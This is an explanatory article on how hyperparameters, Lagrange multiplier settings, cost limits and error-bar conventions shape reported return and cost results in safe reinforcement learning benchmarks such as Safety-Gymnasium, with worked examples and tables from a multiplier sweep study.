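# How hyperparameter choices affect reported results in safe reinforcement learning, and how to read the tables

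## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks measure and what a hyperparameter sweep is

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts the things the agent ought not to do. The agent aims to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. Researchers compare methods on shared simulated tasks and publish tables of reward and cost. These figures depend on many hyperparameters, which are values chosen before training, such as the size of a neural network or the speed at which a penalty grows. A hyperparameter sweep repeats the training with several values of a hyperparameter to show how much the published figures depend on it.

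### A robot, a goal and eight hazards

Many of the field's tasks go back to Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot environments. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced the suite, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, which uses a newer physics engine interface and adds more robots and tasks. One task from the successor, SafetyPointGoal1-v0, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

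The agent controls Point, a small robot on a flat floor with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. The robot has to reach a goal circle, which moves to a new place each time the robot enters it. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the floor also holds eight hazards and one vase. The hazards are circles that the robot can drive through. The source code printed in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* leaves the vase out of the cost calculation, so the robot can knock it around without penalty.

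At each step the agent receives 60 numbers, 12 from the robot's own motion sensors and 16 each for the directions of the goal, the hazards and the vase. Its policy, in practice a neural network, turns these numbers into a probability for every possible action. Training changes the network's weights. An episode is one attempt of 1,000 steps. The simulator shuffles the layout before the next episode so that the agent cannot memorise a route.

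The reward at each step is (D_last − D_now) × β, where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the step and β is a constant. The agent gets a small positive reward for moving closer, a small negative one for moving away, and a bonus for reaching the goal. In the sample code on Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page, each step returns the reward and the cost as separate numbers, and the code totals each over the episode. Papers report these totals, averaged over episodes, as the return and the cost.

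The physical meaning of a cost of 25 depends on the benchmark version. In Safety Gym, the default cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so 25 means that 25 out of 1,000 steps were spent in a hazard. In the formula on Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page, the cost of a step inside a hazard grows with depth, from zero at the edge to its maximum at the centre. Under that formula, 25 is no longer a count of steps, and a robot that clips the edges of hazards accumulates much less cost than one that crosses the middle. Comparing a Safety Gym figure with a Safety-Gymnasium figure therefore requires knowing which rule produced each.

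### The constrained problem

The formal name for such a task is a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost and the limit d, the problem is:

maximise return(π) subject to cost(π) ≤ d

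where π is the policy and both quantities are expected values. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. (Theoretical treatments usually discount later rewards and costs, so that a step far in the future weighs less than the present one. The benchmark tables use plain episode totals.)

The constraint applies to average cost, so a feasible policy can still have high-cost episodes. A policy with a cost of zero in nine out of ten episodes and 250 in the tenth averages 25, which satisfies the constraint at d = 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, such as a limit on the probability of a high-cost episode or on the average cost of the worst episodes, but the benchmarks they started use the average over all episodes.

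Return is a matter of degree, but the cost constraint is either met or missed. Ray and colleagues justify treating the constraint this way with what they call a saturation point, a level of safety beyond which lowering the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. They therefore rank any agent that misses the constraint, however high its return, below every agent that meets it.

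Results from Ji and colleagues on the Goal task, where the cost limit was 25, illustrate the rule. Averaged over runs, CPO reached a return of 20.52 at a cost of 27.44, TRPO-Lagrangian reached 18.99 at 22.87, and PCPO reached 18.79 at 20.48. TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first because it has the higher return of the two algorithms within the limit, and PCPO's lower cost doesn't affect the ranking. CPO ranks last because it exceeded the limit by 2.44, which is harsh when the costs are uncertain averages. For comparisons across many tasks, Ray and colleagues soften the rule and ask for a violation of zero or "within noise of zero".

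Lower cost does earn credit in one measure, the cost per step over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues also track this because a robot learning in the real world does its damage while it learns. With 1,000 steps per episode, d = 25 corresponds to a target of 0.025 per step. Tables of final performance leave this measure out.

### The Lagrangian and its update

The obvious way to make an agent avoid hazards is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty in advance: too small, and the agent learns unsafe behaviour; too severe, and it may learn nothing at all. Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but let training adjust it. They replace the constrained problem with a single expression:

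L(π, λ) = return(π) − λ × (cost(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. We can see why this expression captures the constraint by imagining an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible. Suppose d is 25. If the policy's cost is 30, the bracket is +5, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the cost is 20, the bracket is −5, and any positive λ would increase L, so the opponent picks zero and L equals the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, which solves the original problem.

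Practical algorithms reverse the order of optimisation. They improve the policy with λ fixed, change λ slightly, then improve the policy again. Reversing the order can change the answer in some optimisation problems. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Paternain and co-authors that it does not in constrained reinforcement learning, at least in principle.

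The rule for moving λ comes from the slope of L. When λ rises by one unit, L changes by d − cost. The opponent wants L to fall and so takes a step against the slope, of a size set by η, the multiplier learning rate. Adding the requirement that λ never go below zero gives the basic update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

Three updates with invented costs show how it works. They use the starting value of 1.0 and the learning rate of 0.035 that Spoor and colleagues list, and the limit is 25. The last column gives the cost signal's weight in each policy step, λ/(1 + λ). This weight follows from the code documented on the *Lagrangian Methods* page of OmniSafe, a widely used library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. In that code, the policy follows the reward signal minus λ times the cost signal, all divided by 1 + λ.

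| Update | λ before | Cost | η × (cost − 25) | λ after | Weight of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 45 | +0.70 | 1.70 | 63% |
| 2 | 1.70 | 33 | +0.28 | 1.98 | 66% |
| 3 | 1.98 | 15 | −0.35 | 1.63 | 62% |

In the second update, the cost has already dropped from 45 to 33, but λ still rises because 33 is over the limit. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the running total of all past excesses. It therefore peaks at about the moment the cost falls to the limit, when the agent no longer needs a larger penalty. The agent tends to become too cautious, λ falls, and the cost climbs again. PID updates, which come from control engineering, add terms to damp this swing. The rule also keeps λ from going below zero. If λ had been 0.20 before the third update, the sum would have been −0.15, the rule would have set λ to 0, and the agent would have ignored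 hazards entirely until its cost rose past 25 again.

Published learning rates are hard to compare because their effect depends on the optimiser. Ji and colleagues list a multiplier learning rate of 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian, the common baseline that combines this update with the learning algorithm PPO, and 0.78 for its multi-agent version. But they use the 0.035 with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent ones, and the 0.78 with plain gradient descent. Adam's first step has a size of about η regardless of the excess. In the example above, that step would take λ from 1.00 to about 1.035, whereas the plain rule takes it to 1.70.

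### When the multiplier starts or moves badly

According to Ji and colleagues, the starting value of λ matters in early training. A high value makes exploration safer but may keep the agent from completing the task, while a low value delays the search for safe behaviour. If λ starts at 0.001, their default, η is only 0.0035 and the cost stays at 45, each plain update adds 0.07, and λ needs 15 updates to pass 1. At 20,000 steps per update, the penalty stays light for 300,000 steps. Ray and colleagues trained their Point agents for ten million steps, and in a run that long the delay would probably have little effect on the final figures. The hazards the robot drove through during the delay would show up only in the cost over training.

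A learning rate that is too high can instead make the agent swing between ignoring the hazards and ignoring its task. With η = 0.35, the first update in the table would raise λ from 1 to 8 and the weight of cost to 89%. If the agent then avoided hazards completely, the next update would subtract 0.35 × 25 = 8.75 and reduce λ to zero. Ji and colleagues warn of this oscillation and add that a rate that is too low slows convergence.

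OmniSafe gives a simpler account, in which a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier risks low reward and a small one risks violations. That seems a fair rule of thumb for the starting value, but it is probably too simple for the learning rate, since an oscillating run can finish on either side of the limit depending on when training stops. Cost does not have to fall steadily as the multiplier learning rate increases across a sweep, and a jagged result does not by itself mean the experiment went wrong.

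### Three kinds of choice under one name

Papers use the word "hyperparameter" for choices that have little in common. Ji and colleagues list the policy learning rate (0.0003), the multiplier learning rate (0.035) and the cost limit (25.00) in a single column of their settings table. OmniSafe lists the cost limit with the multiplier's settings. Ray and colleagues also call the cost limit, d, a hyperparameter, but add that it is for the system's human designer to set.

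The policy learning rate, the network size and the number of steps between updates are settings of the learner, and would be needed even without a constraint. They can differ widely between implementations that are all called PPO-Lagrangian. For the Point robot, Ray and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, Ji and colleagues used two layers of 64, and Spoor and colleagues used two layers of 512. A difference between their results could come from the learner alone.

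The multiplier's learning rate and starting value are settings of the constraint mechanism, the part of the method that pushes the policy to reduce cost when it exceeds the limit. Some methods instead use a penalty factor κ, a fixed weight on the excess cost. With κ = 2 and a cost limit of d = 25, such a method deducts 10 from the return when the cost is 30 and nothing when it is 20.

Unlike the settings of the learner and the mechanism, the cost limit d defines the problem they are meant to solve. An agent with a cost of 20 is feasible at d = 25 but infeasible at d = 10. A drop in return when d is lowered from 25 to 10 doesn't count against the method, because even a perfect method might earn less under the stricter limit. A sweep over the multiplier learning rate tests whether a method still works when that rate is chosen carelessly, whereas a sweep over d shows how much return the task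 allows at each level of safety.

### Runs, seeds and the figure after ±

Training involves chance in the initial weights of the network, the layouts, and the actions the policy samples. A seed is the integer that starts the random number generator, and a run is one complete training from one seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) emphasises that two runs with identical hyperparameters and different seeds can produce agents that behave very differently. So researchers train several times and report a mean with some figure after a ± sign.

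Take five invented runs whose costs come out at 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30. Their mean is 24.

The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely single runs spread around that mean. The deviations are −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, and their squares add up to 90. Dividing by 4 gives 22.5, whose square root is about 4.7. The divisor is 4 rather than 5 because the deviations are measured from the mean of these same five runs. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains that once the mean and four of the values are known, the fifth follows, so only four are free to vary.

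The standard error (SE) measures the uncertainty of the mean. It is the SD divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4.7/√5 = 2.1. With twenty runs instead of five, the SE would halve, but the SD would stay about the same because adding runs doesn't make the agents more alike.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true mean in 95% of repetitions. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses the common formula, mean ± 1.96 × SE, which here gives 24 ± 4.2, or 19.8 to 28.2. This formula assumes a normal distribution and a known SD. With only five runs, the SD is a rough estimate. Student's t distribution accounts for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the interval to 24 ± 5.9, or 18.1 to 29.9.

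| What stands after the ± | Printed result |
|---|---|
| SD | 24 ± 4.7 |
| SE | 24 ± 2.1 |
| 95% interval, normal recipe | 24 ± 4.2 |
| 95% interval, t distribution | 24 ± 5.9 |

All four lines describe the same five runs. A reader can't tell from the size of the number which one a paper has printed, because at five runs the SD and the normal interval are almost equal. Convention doesn't help either, because it varies by field. In biomedical journals, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) found the SD mostly in clinical articles and the SE mostly in basic science.

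The SE is the easiest of these to misread, because it looks like a measure of spread and is always smaller than the SD. Mean ± SE is also a weak interval for the mean. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, its coverage is 68% for large samples and only 58% for samples of three. The same calculation gives 63% for five. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises against reporting the SE at all, and warns that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim.

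The choice between reporting spread and certainty matters for safety. The mean of 24 is within the limit of 25, but the runs at 27 and 30 exceed it. A reader who wants to know how the method does on average needs the confidence interval, while one who will train and deploy a single agent needs the SD or, better still, the list of runs.

### One at a time, or every combination

A setting is one choice of values for all of a method's hyperparameters, and a sweep consists of several training runs at each of several settings. In a one-at-a-time sweep, a single hyperparameter changes while the others stay at a baseline, often a benchmark suite's defaults. Spoor and colleagues swept the multiplier λ this way. They switched off its automatic update, fixed it at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and trained ten seeds at each value, for 250 runs per task.

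A grid sweep trains at every combination of the chosen values. With five multiplier learning rates, five starting values and four policy learning rates, there are 100 settings, or 1,000 runs at ten seeds each. Sweeping the same three hyperparameters one at a time takes 120 runs, because there are only 12 settings: the baseline and eleven others that each change one value. Spoor and colleagues needed about 23 processor core-hours per run. At that rate, the grid would take about 23,000 core-hours and the one-at-a-time sweep about 2,760.

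Varying hyperparameters jointly is more expensive than varying them one at a time, but it shows how they interact, and there is good reason to expect interactions in Lagrangian methods. The convergence theory that Spoor and colleagues cite, from Borkar (2005), requires the policy to adapt faster than the multiplier. Whether a multiplier learning rate is too high therefore depends on how fast the policy learns. A one-at-a-time sweep might show costs fluctuating widely once the multiplier learning rate η passes 0.1, but it would show this only for the baseline's policy learning rate. At another policy learning rate, the fluctuations could begin at a much lower η or not at all.

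## Sweeping a fixed Lagrange multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Fixing λ for a whole run removes the risk that multiplier updates outpace the policy. For a given learner, return and cost then depend only on the penalty weight. Spoor and colleagues released a sweep of this kind in October 2025 and a much larger version, covering eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in March 2026. In Circle, Goal, Button and Push, the Point robot performs a navigation task while avoiding certain areas or objects. In Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, a simulated body with motorised joints moves forward as fast as it can and incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

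At 250 runs per task, the sweep took 2,000 runs. Another 480 runs compared three ways of setting λ: holding it at the value taken from the sweep for a given cost limit, adjusting it with the basic update, and adjusting it with a PID update. Each method ran on eight tasks at two cost limits with ten seeds. Together, the 2,480 runs used about 57,000 core-hours.

### From a multiplier to a point on a curve

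Each run lasted 35 million steps, and its score is the average return and average cost over the last 5% of training, or 1.75 million steps. The policy was updated every 20,000 steps, so the score averages about 87 versions of it. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, instead scores the final policy over 128 episodes. With λ fixed, the two methods should give similar scores, because little changes late in training. The scores can differ a lot when λ keeps changing. For example, a cost that swings between 10 and 40 averages 25, even though almost no version of the policy has a cost of 25.

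Averaging over the ten seeds gives a mean cost and a mean return for each λ. Each λ is then a point on a plot with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. Spoor and colleagues smooth the 25 points into a curve, which is their estimate of the return-cost frontier, or the highest return reached at each level of cost.

What a given λ means in these plots depends on a rescaling step. The policy's network receives two gradients, one showing how to change its weights to raise the return and the other how to change them to raise the cost. Spoor and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by

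β = size of return gradient / size of cost gradient

and only then weight the two by 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the push towards reward and the push away from cost are equally strong. At λ = 0.1 the push away from cost is a tenth as strong as the other, and at λ = 10 it is ten times as strong. This holds on Goal, where returns are in the twenties, as well as on Hopper, where they exceed 1,000. Without the rescaling, the same λ could be a crushing penalty on one task and a negligible one on another.

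The drawback is that λ no longer measures how much return the agent would give up to avoid one unit of cost. That amount is now λ × β, and β drifts during training.

### What the slope means

The slope of the frontier is the extra return gained by allowing one more unit of cost. Suppose the best return on a task rises from 20 to 40 as the cost goes from 0 to 20, and then only from 40 to 42 as the cost goes from 20 to 120. The slope is 1 on the first stretch and 0.02 on the second. Tightening the limit from 20 to 15 lowers the best return by 5, while tightening it from 120 to 115 lowers it by 0.1. Spoor and colleagues call the constraint restrictive where the curve is steep. They add that a steep stretch isn't necessarily harder to learn, but lowering the cost there gives up more return.

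The slope also determines which point on the curve a given λ leads to, at least for a perfect learner without the rescaling. Such a learner maximises return − λ × cost, so it accepts more cost as long as each extra unit adds more than λ to the return, and it stops where the slope has fallen to λ. If the curve flattens steadily, each λ in the relevant range has its own stopping point.

Suppose instead that the frontier is straight, with each unit of cost adding 0.2 of return from 0 to 100. The best policy then has a cost of 100 at λ = 0.19, where each extra unit of cost raises the objective, and a cost of 0 at λ = 0.21, where each extra unit lowers it. At exactly 0.2, all the policies on the line tie, so the objective doesn't favor a cost of 25 over any other.

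*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of this problem. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. If both regions have the same weight and it is higher than the base's, the best policy stays in one region permanently. If it is lower, the best policy returns to the base every other step, which leaves only half the time for two regions that together need two thirds. If all three weights are equal, every policy scores the same. The constrained problem has a simple solution, which is to choose between the available moves with equal probability, but no fixed weighting reliably leads a learner to it.

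In practice, training responds less sharply to λ than this argument implies. PPO stops well short of a perfect optimum and β keeps changing the exchange rate, so a sweep can still produce points spread along a nearly straight frontier. But the argument does give a reason to expect cost to be sensitive to λ wherever the frontier is nearly straight.

### Circle, Button and Hopper

Spoor and colleagues single out three of their eight curves. On Circle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so a designer who can tolerate a cost of 100 would lose very little return by lowering the limit to 30, but a great deal by lowering it to 5. On Button, the slope is roughly constant, so each unit reduction in cost lowers return by about the same amount. On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300.

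Hopper's second steep stretch is odd. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that if every randomised policy is available, the best return is a concave function of the limit, so its slope never rises as the limit loosens. This holds because policies can be mixed. Choosing at random before each episode between a policy with a cost of 25 and one with a cost well above 300 gives an average return and cost on the straight line between the two. On Hopper, that line passes above the measured curve at 300. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses mixtures in the same way to fill in the frontier between policies that weighted sums can find.

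So the dent in Hopper's curve can't be part of the true frontier. It more likely comes from how PPO learns this task, from the smoothing, or from both. A perfect learner with a fixed multiplier would also never stop in such a dent, because policies there lie off the convex hull, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as the set of policies that are best for some weighting of the objectives.

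Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example of what happens instead. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x under a limit that lies between 0 and 1. With the penalised objective cos x + c sin x, every coefficient c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary. No coefficient gives the correct solution, which lies between these two values of x.

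Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks, because they depend on the scales of return and cost. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make a curve 100 times steeper without changing the robot's options. Spoor and colleagues find that the velocity tasks generally have steeper curves than the navigation tasks. They attribute this to the different scales, but still conclude that the velocity tasks are more restrictive, which doesn't follow from the slopes.

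The share of return lost is a fairer measure, and it reverses the comparison for at least one pair of tasks. On Button, the best mean return among methods within the limit fell 91%, from 5.41 at a limit of 25 to 0.47 at a limit of 10. On Hopper, it fell 2%, from 1,713 at a limit of 400 to 1,683 at a limit of 25.

### Why no value of λ carries over

To find the λ for a given cost limit, Spoor and colleagues plot cost against λ and read off where the curve crosses the limit. The crossing point varies by task because the cost curves differ in height and shape. A stricter limit also needs a larger λ. In the first version of the study, which had four tasks, they looked for a rule and found that the λ that met the limit rose with task complexity but dropped again for Push, the most complex task.

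For a perfect learner, raising λ can never raise the cost or the return. The measured curves mostly fit this, except for short stretches on Push and Hopper where the return rises slightly with λ. Spoor and colleagues suspect these rises are a by-product of smoothing across seeds whose results vary a lot.

Reading λ off the curve was unreliable. When Spoor and colleagues trained new agents at the values chosen for a cost limit of 25, the mean costs ranged from 0.52 on Ant to 28.05 on Push, with 4.75 on Circle and 14.11 on Button. The fitted curve implied a cost of about 25 on Button, and they attribute the gap to smoothing. That may well be right, though if cost changes quickly with λ, a small error in reading λ would produce a large error in cost.

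Ramirez and colleagues argue that penalty coefficients in general have this problem. Because a coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a level, the only way to learn which level it produces is to train a model. In one of their examples, which required removing at least half of a neural network's parameters, finding a suitable coefficient by repeatedly halving the search range took seven full training runs. Even a multiplier that acts only after training has to be tuned to the task. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use one to make a trained policy less likely to take costly actions, and set its upper bound separately for each environment.

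Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits transfer between tasks more naturally than coefficients do, because a limit is in the same units as the quantity it restricts. Spoor's frontiers support this only partly. A limit of 25 specifies the permitted cost equally clearly on every task, but how much it reduces return depends on the frontier's local slope, which differs between tasks and along a single frontier.

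### One cost limit is one point on the curve

Suppose a cautious method always ends up 5 units under its limit, while another ends up right at it. On the steep part of the invented frontier above, the cautious method gets 5 points less return and clearly loses. On the flat part it gets only 0.1 less, and the two look equal. If the other method overshoots by a unit or two at one of the limits, it drops out of the ranking at that limit. A reader can't infer the results at other limits from a table that reports only one.

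The 480 comparison runs partly support this. In six of the eight tasks, the top-ranked way of setting λ changed when the limit changed. On Circle, for instance, the fixed λ ranked first at a limit of 10 and the PID update at 25. Only Walker2d had the same winner at both limits, and on Goal no method met the limit of 25. Some of these reversals may be noise, since single runs differed widely, but the results don't show that any method is best in general.

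Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several limits per task, chosen from steeper and flatter parts of each curve.

| Task | Limits in their own comparison | Limits they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10, 25 | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 10, 25 | 15, 40 |
| Button | 10, 25 | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 25 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 25, 400 | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 25, 400 | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 25, 400 | 5, 400 |
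| Ant | 25, 400 | 5, 400 |

Hopper has three limits, one for each stretch of its curve. Circle's limit of 20 is at the bend in its curve, and its limit of 150 is far along the flat part. Button's two limits are harder to justify this way because the slope of its curve hardly changes, but they are far enough apart to at least show whether a method can hit different targets.

The usual cost limit of 25 does not appear in the last column. On Circle it falls just past the bend in the curve, where the constraint has almost no effect on return, and on Hopper it falls about where the slope changes. Near the bend, a small difference in cost can accompany a large difference in return or almost none, depending on which side of the bend a method is on.

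Newer papers have still mostly kept the cost limit of 25. *CRAX* counts a policy as safe when its cost stays below 25. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) ran its baselines at 25, except for one method designed to aim for zero cost. Papers presumably keep using this limit because sharing one makes their results easier to compare.

Some authors have begun to compare curves instead. *SHAPO* (2026) notes that the starting value of λ shapes the trade-off in Lagrangian methods, and judges its own method by whether it moves the whole frontier of return against cost. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tried to trace the frontier of a PPO-Lagrangian baseline by training it at cost limits of 15 and 35. On one level of FormulaOne, a simulated driving task, tightening the limit only widened the violation, and no usable frontier appeared. Sweeping the cost limit d has this weakness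 because the points spread out along the frontier only if the multiplier update brings the cost to each limit. A sweep of fixed multipliers doesn't depend on that update.

### How much of the curve belongs to the learner

An empirical frontier shows the best trade-offs one learner reached, and another learner may do better or worse. Spoor and colleagues used PPO for all 2,480 runs and added a small test on Circle with SAC, which learns from stored past experience as well as from the latest steps. The SAC frontier had a different shape, and PPO reached the better trade-off. They treat this result as preliminary because it comes from five seeds on one task.

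The SAC curve also depends on SAC's own settings. Spoor and colleagues set its policy learning rate to 0.000005, compared with 0.0003 for PPO. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* used the same low rate for SAC on the Goal tasks, where raising it to 0.0003 reduced the return to about zero. A sweep of λ at the higher rate would have produced a frontier with returns near zero, and a reader might have blamed the task or the constraint.

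The curves also changed between the two versions of Spoor's study. In the first version, return and cost were almost linearly related, and none of the four tasks showed a clear frontier. That version also reports training with the basic update at six cost limits from 10 to 200. Costs approached their limits, but on Push at a limit of 50, the return was apparently still changing when training stopped.

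The first version did not rescale by β, and its values of λ stopped at 3 instead of 10. In principle, these differences affect only which points on the frontier the sweep reaches. But the first sweep may have covered only a short piece of each curve, which could look straight even if the full curve bends.

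## Comparing mean cost with the cost limit when runs vary

The rankings from the 480 comparison runs depend on whether each method's mean cost over ten runs is within the limit. For every task, limit and method, Spoor and colleagues print the mean return and mean cost, each with its standard deviation. They mark a mean cost in red if it exceeds the limit, and they mark the remaining method with the highest return in green. A single unusual run can change a method's colour and therefore which method wins.

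Papers commonly compare mean cost with the cost limit to decide whether a method is safe. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares reward only among methods that meet the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) calls a policy safe if its average cost is no higher than the limit, and averages over only three training runs.

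The table below gives Spoor's costs for the four velocity tasks. Bold marks a mean above the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed λ | Basic update | PID update | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 25 | 6.31 ± 6.25 | 24.54 ± 6.23 | **26.56 ± 15.69** | Basic, 1,683 |
| Hopper | 400 | **428.91 ± 198.81** | 357.75 ± 35.00 | 347.49 ± 44.96 | PID, 1,713 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2.96 ± 3.82 | 22.64 ± 5.61 | **29.82 ± 12.71** | Basic, 3,128 |
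| Walker2d | 400 | **410.22 ± 318.62** | 381.70 ± 58.99 | **417.78 ± 25.41** | Basic, 3,400 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.82 ± 2.95 | 22.26 ± 15.09 | 16.76 ± 28.28 | PID, 2,965 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 283.79 ± 427.59 | 315.36 ± 190.69 | 386.97 ± 62.40 | Fixed, 4,089 |
| Ant | 25 | 0.52 ± 0.95 | **27.75 ± 4.96** | 18.60 ± 7.60 | PID, 3,332 |
| Ant | 400 | **506.27 ± 295.64** | 323.48 ± 162.65 | 376.74 ± 132.07 | Basic, 2,727 |

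It isn't entirely clear what these SDs measure. Spoor and colleagues discuss them as variation across the ten seeds, but a caption to a plot of the same results describes SDs over the last 5% of training steps. Much of the spread must come from differences between runs, because a policy trained with a fixed λ changes little late in training, but the SD for the fixed λ on HalfCheetah is 427.59. The calculations below treat each reported SD as the SD of ten run averages. If the SDs also include variation within runs, they somewhat overstate the differences between runs.

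### The average, the next run and the next episode

People can mean three things when they ask whether a method keeps its cost under 25. A researcher comparing algorithms wants to know whether the expected cost across all the agents an algorithm might produce is under 25. An engineer about to train one agent wants to know whether that agent's average cost will be under 25. A person standing next to a robot wants to know whether the cost of its next episode will be under 25.

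The researcher needs the SE, and the engineer needs the SD over runs and a rough idea of the distribution's shape. Neither figure helps the person next to the robot, because each navigation run's score averages about 1,750 episodes, which removes nearly all the variation between episodes. For example, if single episodes were independent and had an SD of 40, they would contribute an SD of only 40/√1,750, or about 1, to a run's average.

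Theoretical guarantees differ in the same way. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy the algorithm executes has an expected cost within the limit. This guarantee applies to the engineer's run, although single episodes can still exceed the limit.

In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) measured how often single episodes exceed the cost limit. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on three navigation tasks with a limit of 15 and ten seeds. The average cost settled near 15, as intended, but about 35% of episodes had a cost above 15. If the costs had been distributed symmetrically, about half of the episodes would have exceeded the limit. The lower share suggests that most episodes had fairly low costs and a minority had very high ones. When Jung and colleagues trained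 agents to exceed the limit in only 10% or 20% of episodes, their method came close to those targets, but PPO-Lagrangian still had the highest return.

Two methods can rank differently by mean cost than by their share of safe episodes. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports the share of episodes with no cost at all, which it calls the safety probability. On the Circle task with a car-like robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 18 and a safety probability of 81%, while PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 22 and a safety probability of 86%. PPO-Lagrangian violated the constraint in fewer episodes, but those episodes averaged a cost of about 157, compared with about 95 for TRPO-Lagrangian. These are averages over five seeds with large SDs, so the order may not be reliable, but the example shows that we can't infer from mean cost alone how often an agent is unsafe.

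### Two costs of 25.5 on the Goal task

On Goal, where no method met the limit of 25, two of the three mean costs are 25.48 ± 1.82 and 25.52 ± 0.56. The means are nearly equal, but the first has a ± more than three times as large, so it is a much less precise estimate of the expected cost.

Dividing each SD by √10 gives SEs of 0.58 and 0.18. The first mean is 0.48 above the limit, or 0.8 SEs, which chance could easily produce. The second is 0.52 above, or 2.9 SEs. For ten runs, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives a multiplier of 2.262 for a 95% confidence interval, so the intervals are:

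- 25.48 ± 1.30, or 24.2 to 26.8
- 25.52 ± 0.40, or 25.1 to 25.9

Only the second interval lies entirely above 25. So the more consistent method is the one we can convict, even though its excess is only 2% of the limit. Few designers would care about 2%, and the engineer might well prefer this method because its runs are so predictable. (Spoor's full table has 48 costs. If every expected cost were exactly at its limit, two or three of the 48 intervals would still miss the limit by chance.)

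The same calculation gives an interval for each of the 24 costs in the velocity tasks. Seven of the costs are in bold because they exceed their limits, but none of the seven has an interval entirely above its limit. The closest is the PID update on Walker2d at a limit of 400, whose interval runs from 399.6 to 436.0. Of the 17 costs within the limit, seven have intervals entirely below it, including all four fixed-λ results at a limit of 25, which were far below it. The other ten intervals include the limit, so the expected costs of those methods could be too high.

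The test is even weaker with fewer runs. The interval's half-width is 0.72 SDs with ten runs and 2.48 SDs with three. With three runs and an SD of 5, a method would need a mean cost below 12.6 for its whole interval to fall under 25.

### A feasible method whose runs often fail

On Hopper at a limit of 25, the basic update has a mean cost of 24.54 ± 6.23 (SD). It counts as feasible, and it ranks first because the only other method within the limit has a much lower return. But the limit is only 0.46, or 0.07 SDs, above the mean. If costs are roughly normally distributed across runs, about 47% of runs will exceed 25.

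The PID update has a mean cost of 26.56 ± 15.69, which counts as a violation. By the same approximation, about 54% of its runs exceed the limit. The two means differ by about 2, with a standard error of 5.3, so ten runs per method don't show which method has the lower expected cost.

Even the 47% is a rough figure, because it is calculated as if the sample mean were the true mean. The 95% interval for the mean is 20.1 to 29.0, and across that range the share of runs exceeding the limit would go from about a fifth to about three quarters.

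Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that a method that does well on average may still produce runs that violate the constraint, and that a method with a worse average may produce runs that satisfy it.

### Why the colour is close to a coin toss

These near misses result from how the methods work. As long as λ is positive, the basic update can settle only if the average cost equals the limit, and PID updates have the same target. With a limit of 25, a method that worked perfectly would therefore have an expected cost of 25, and the mean of its ten runs would be above 25 about as often as below it.

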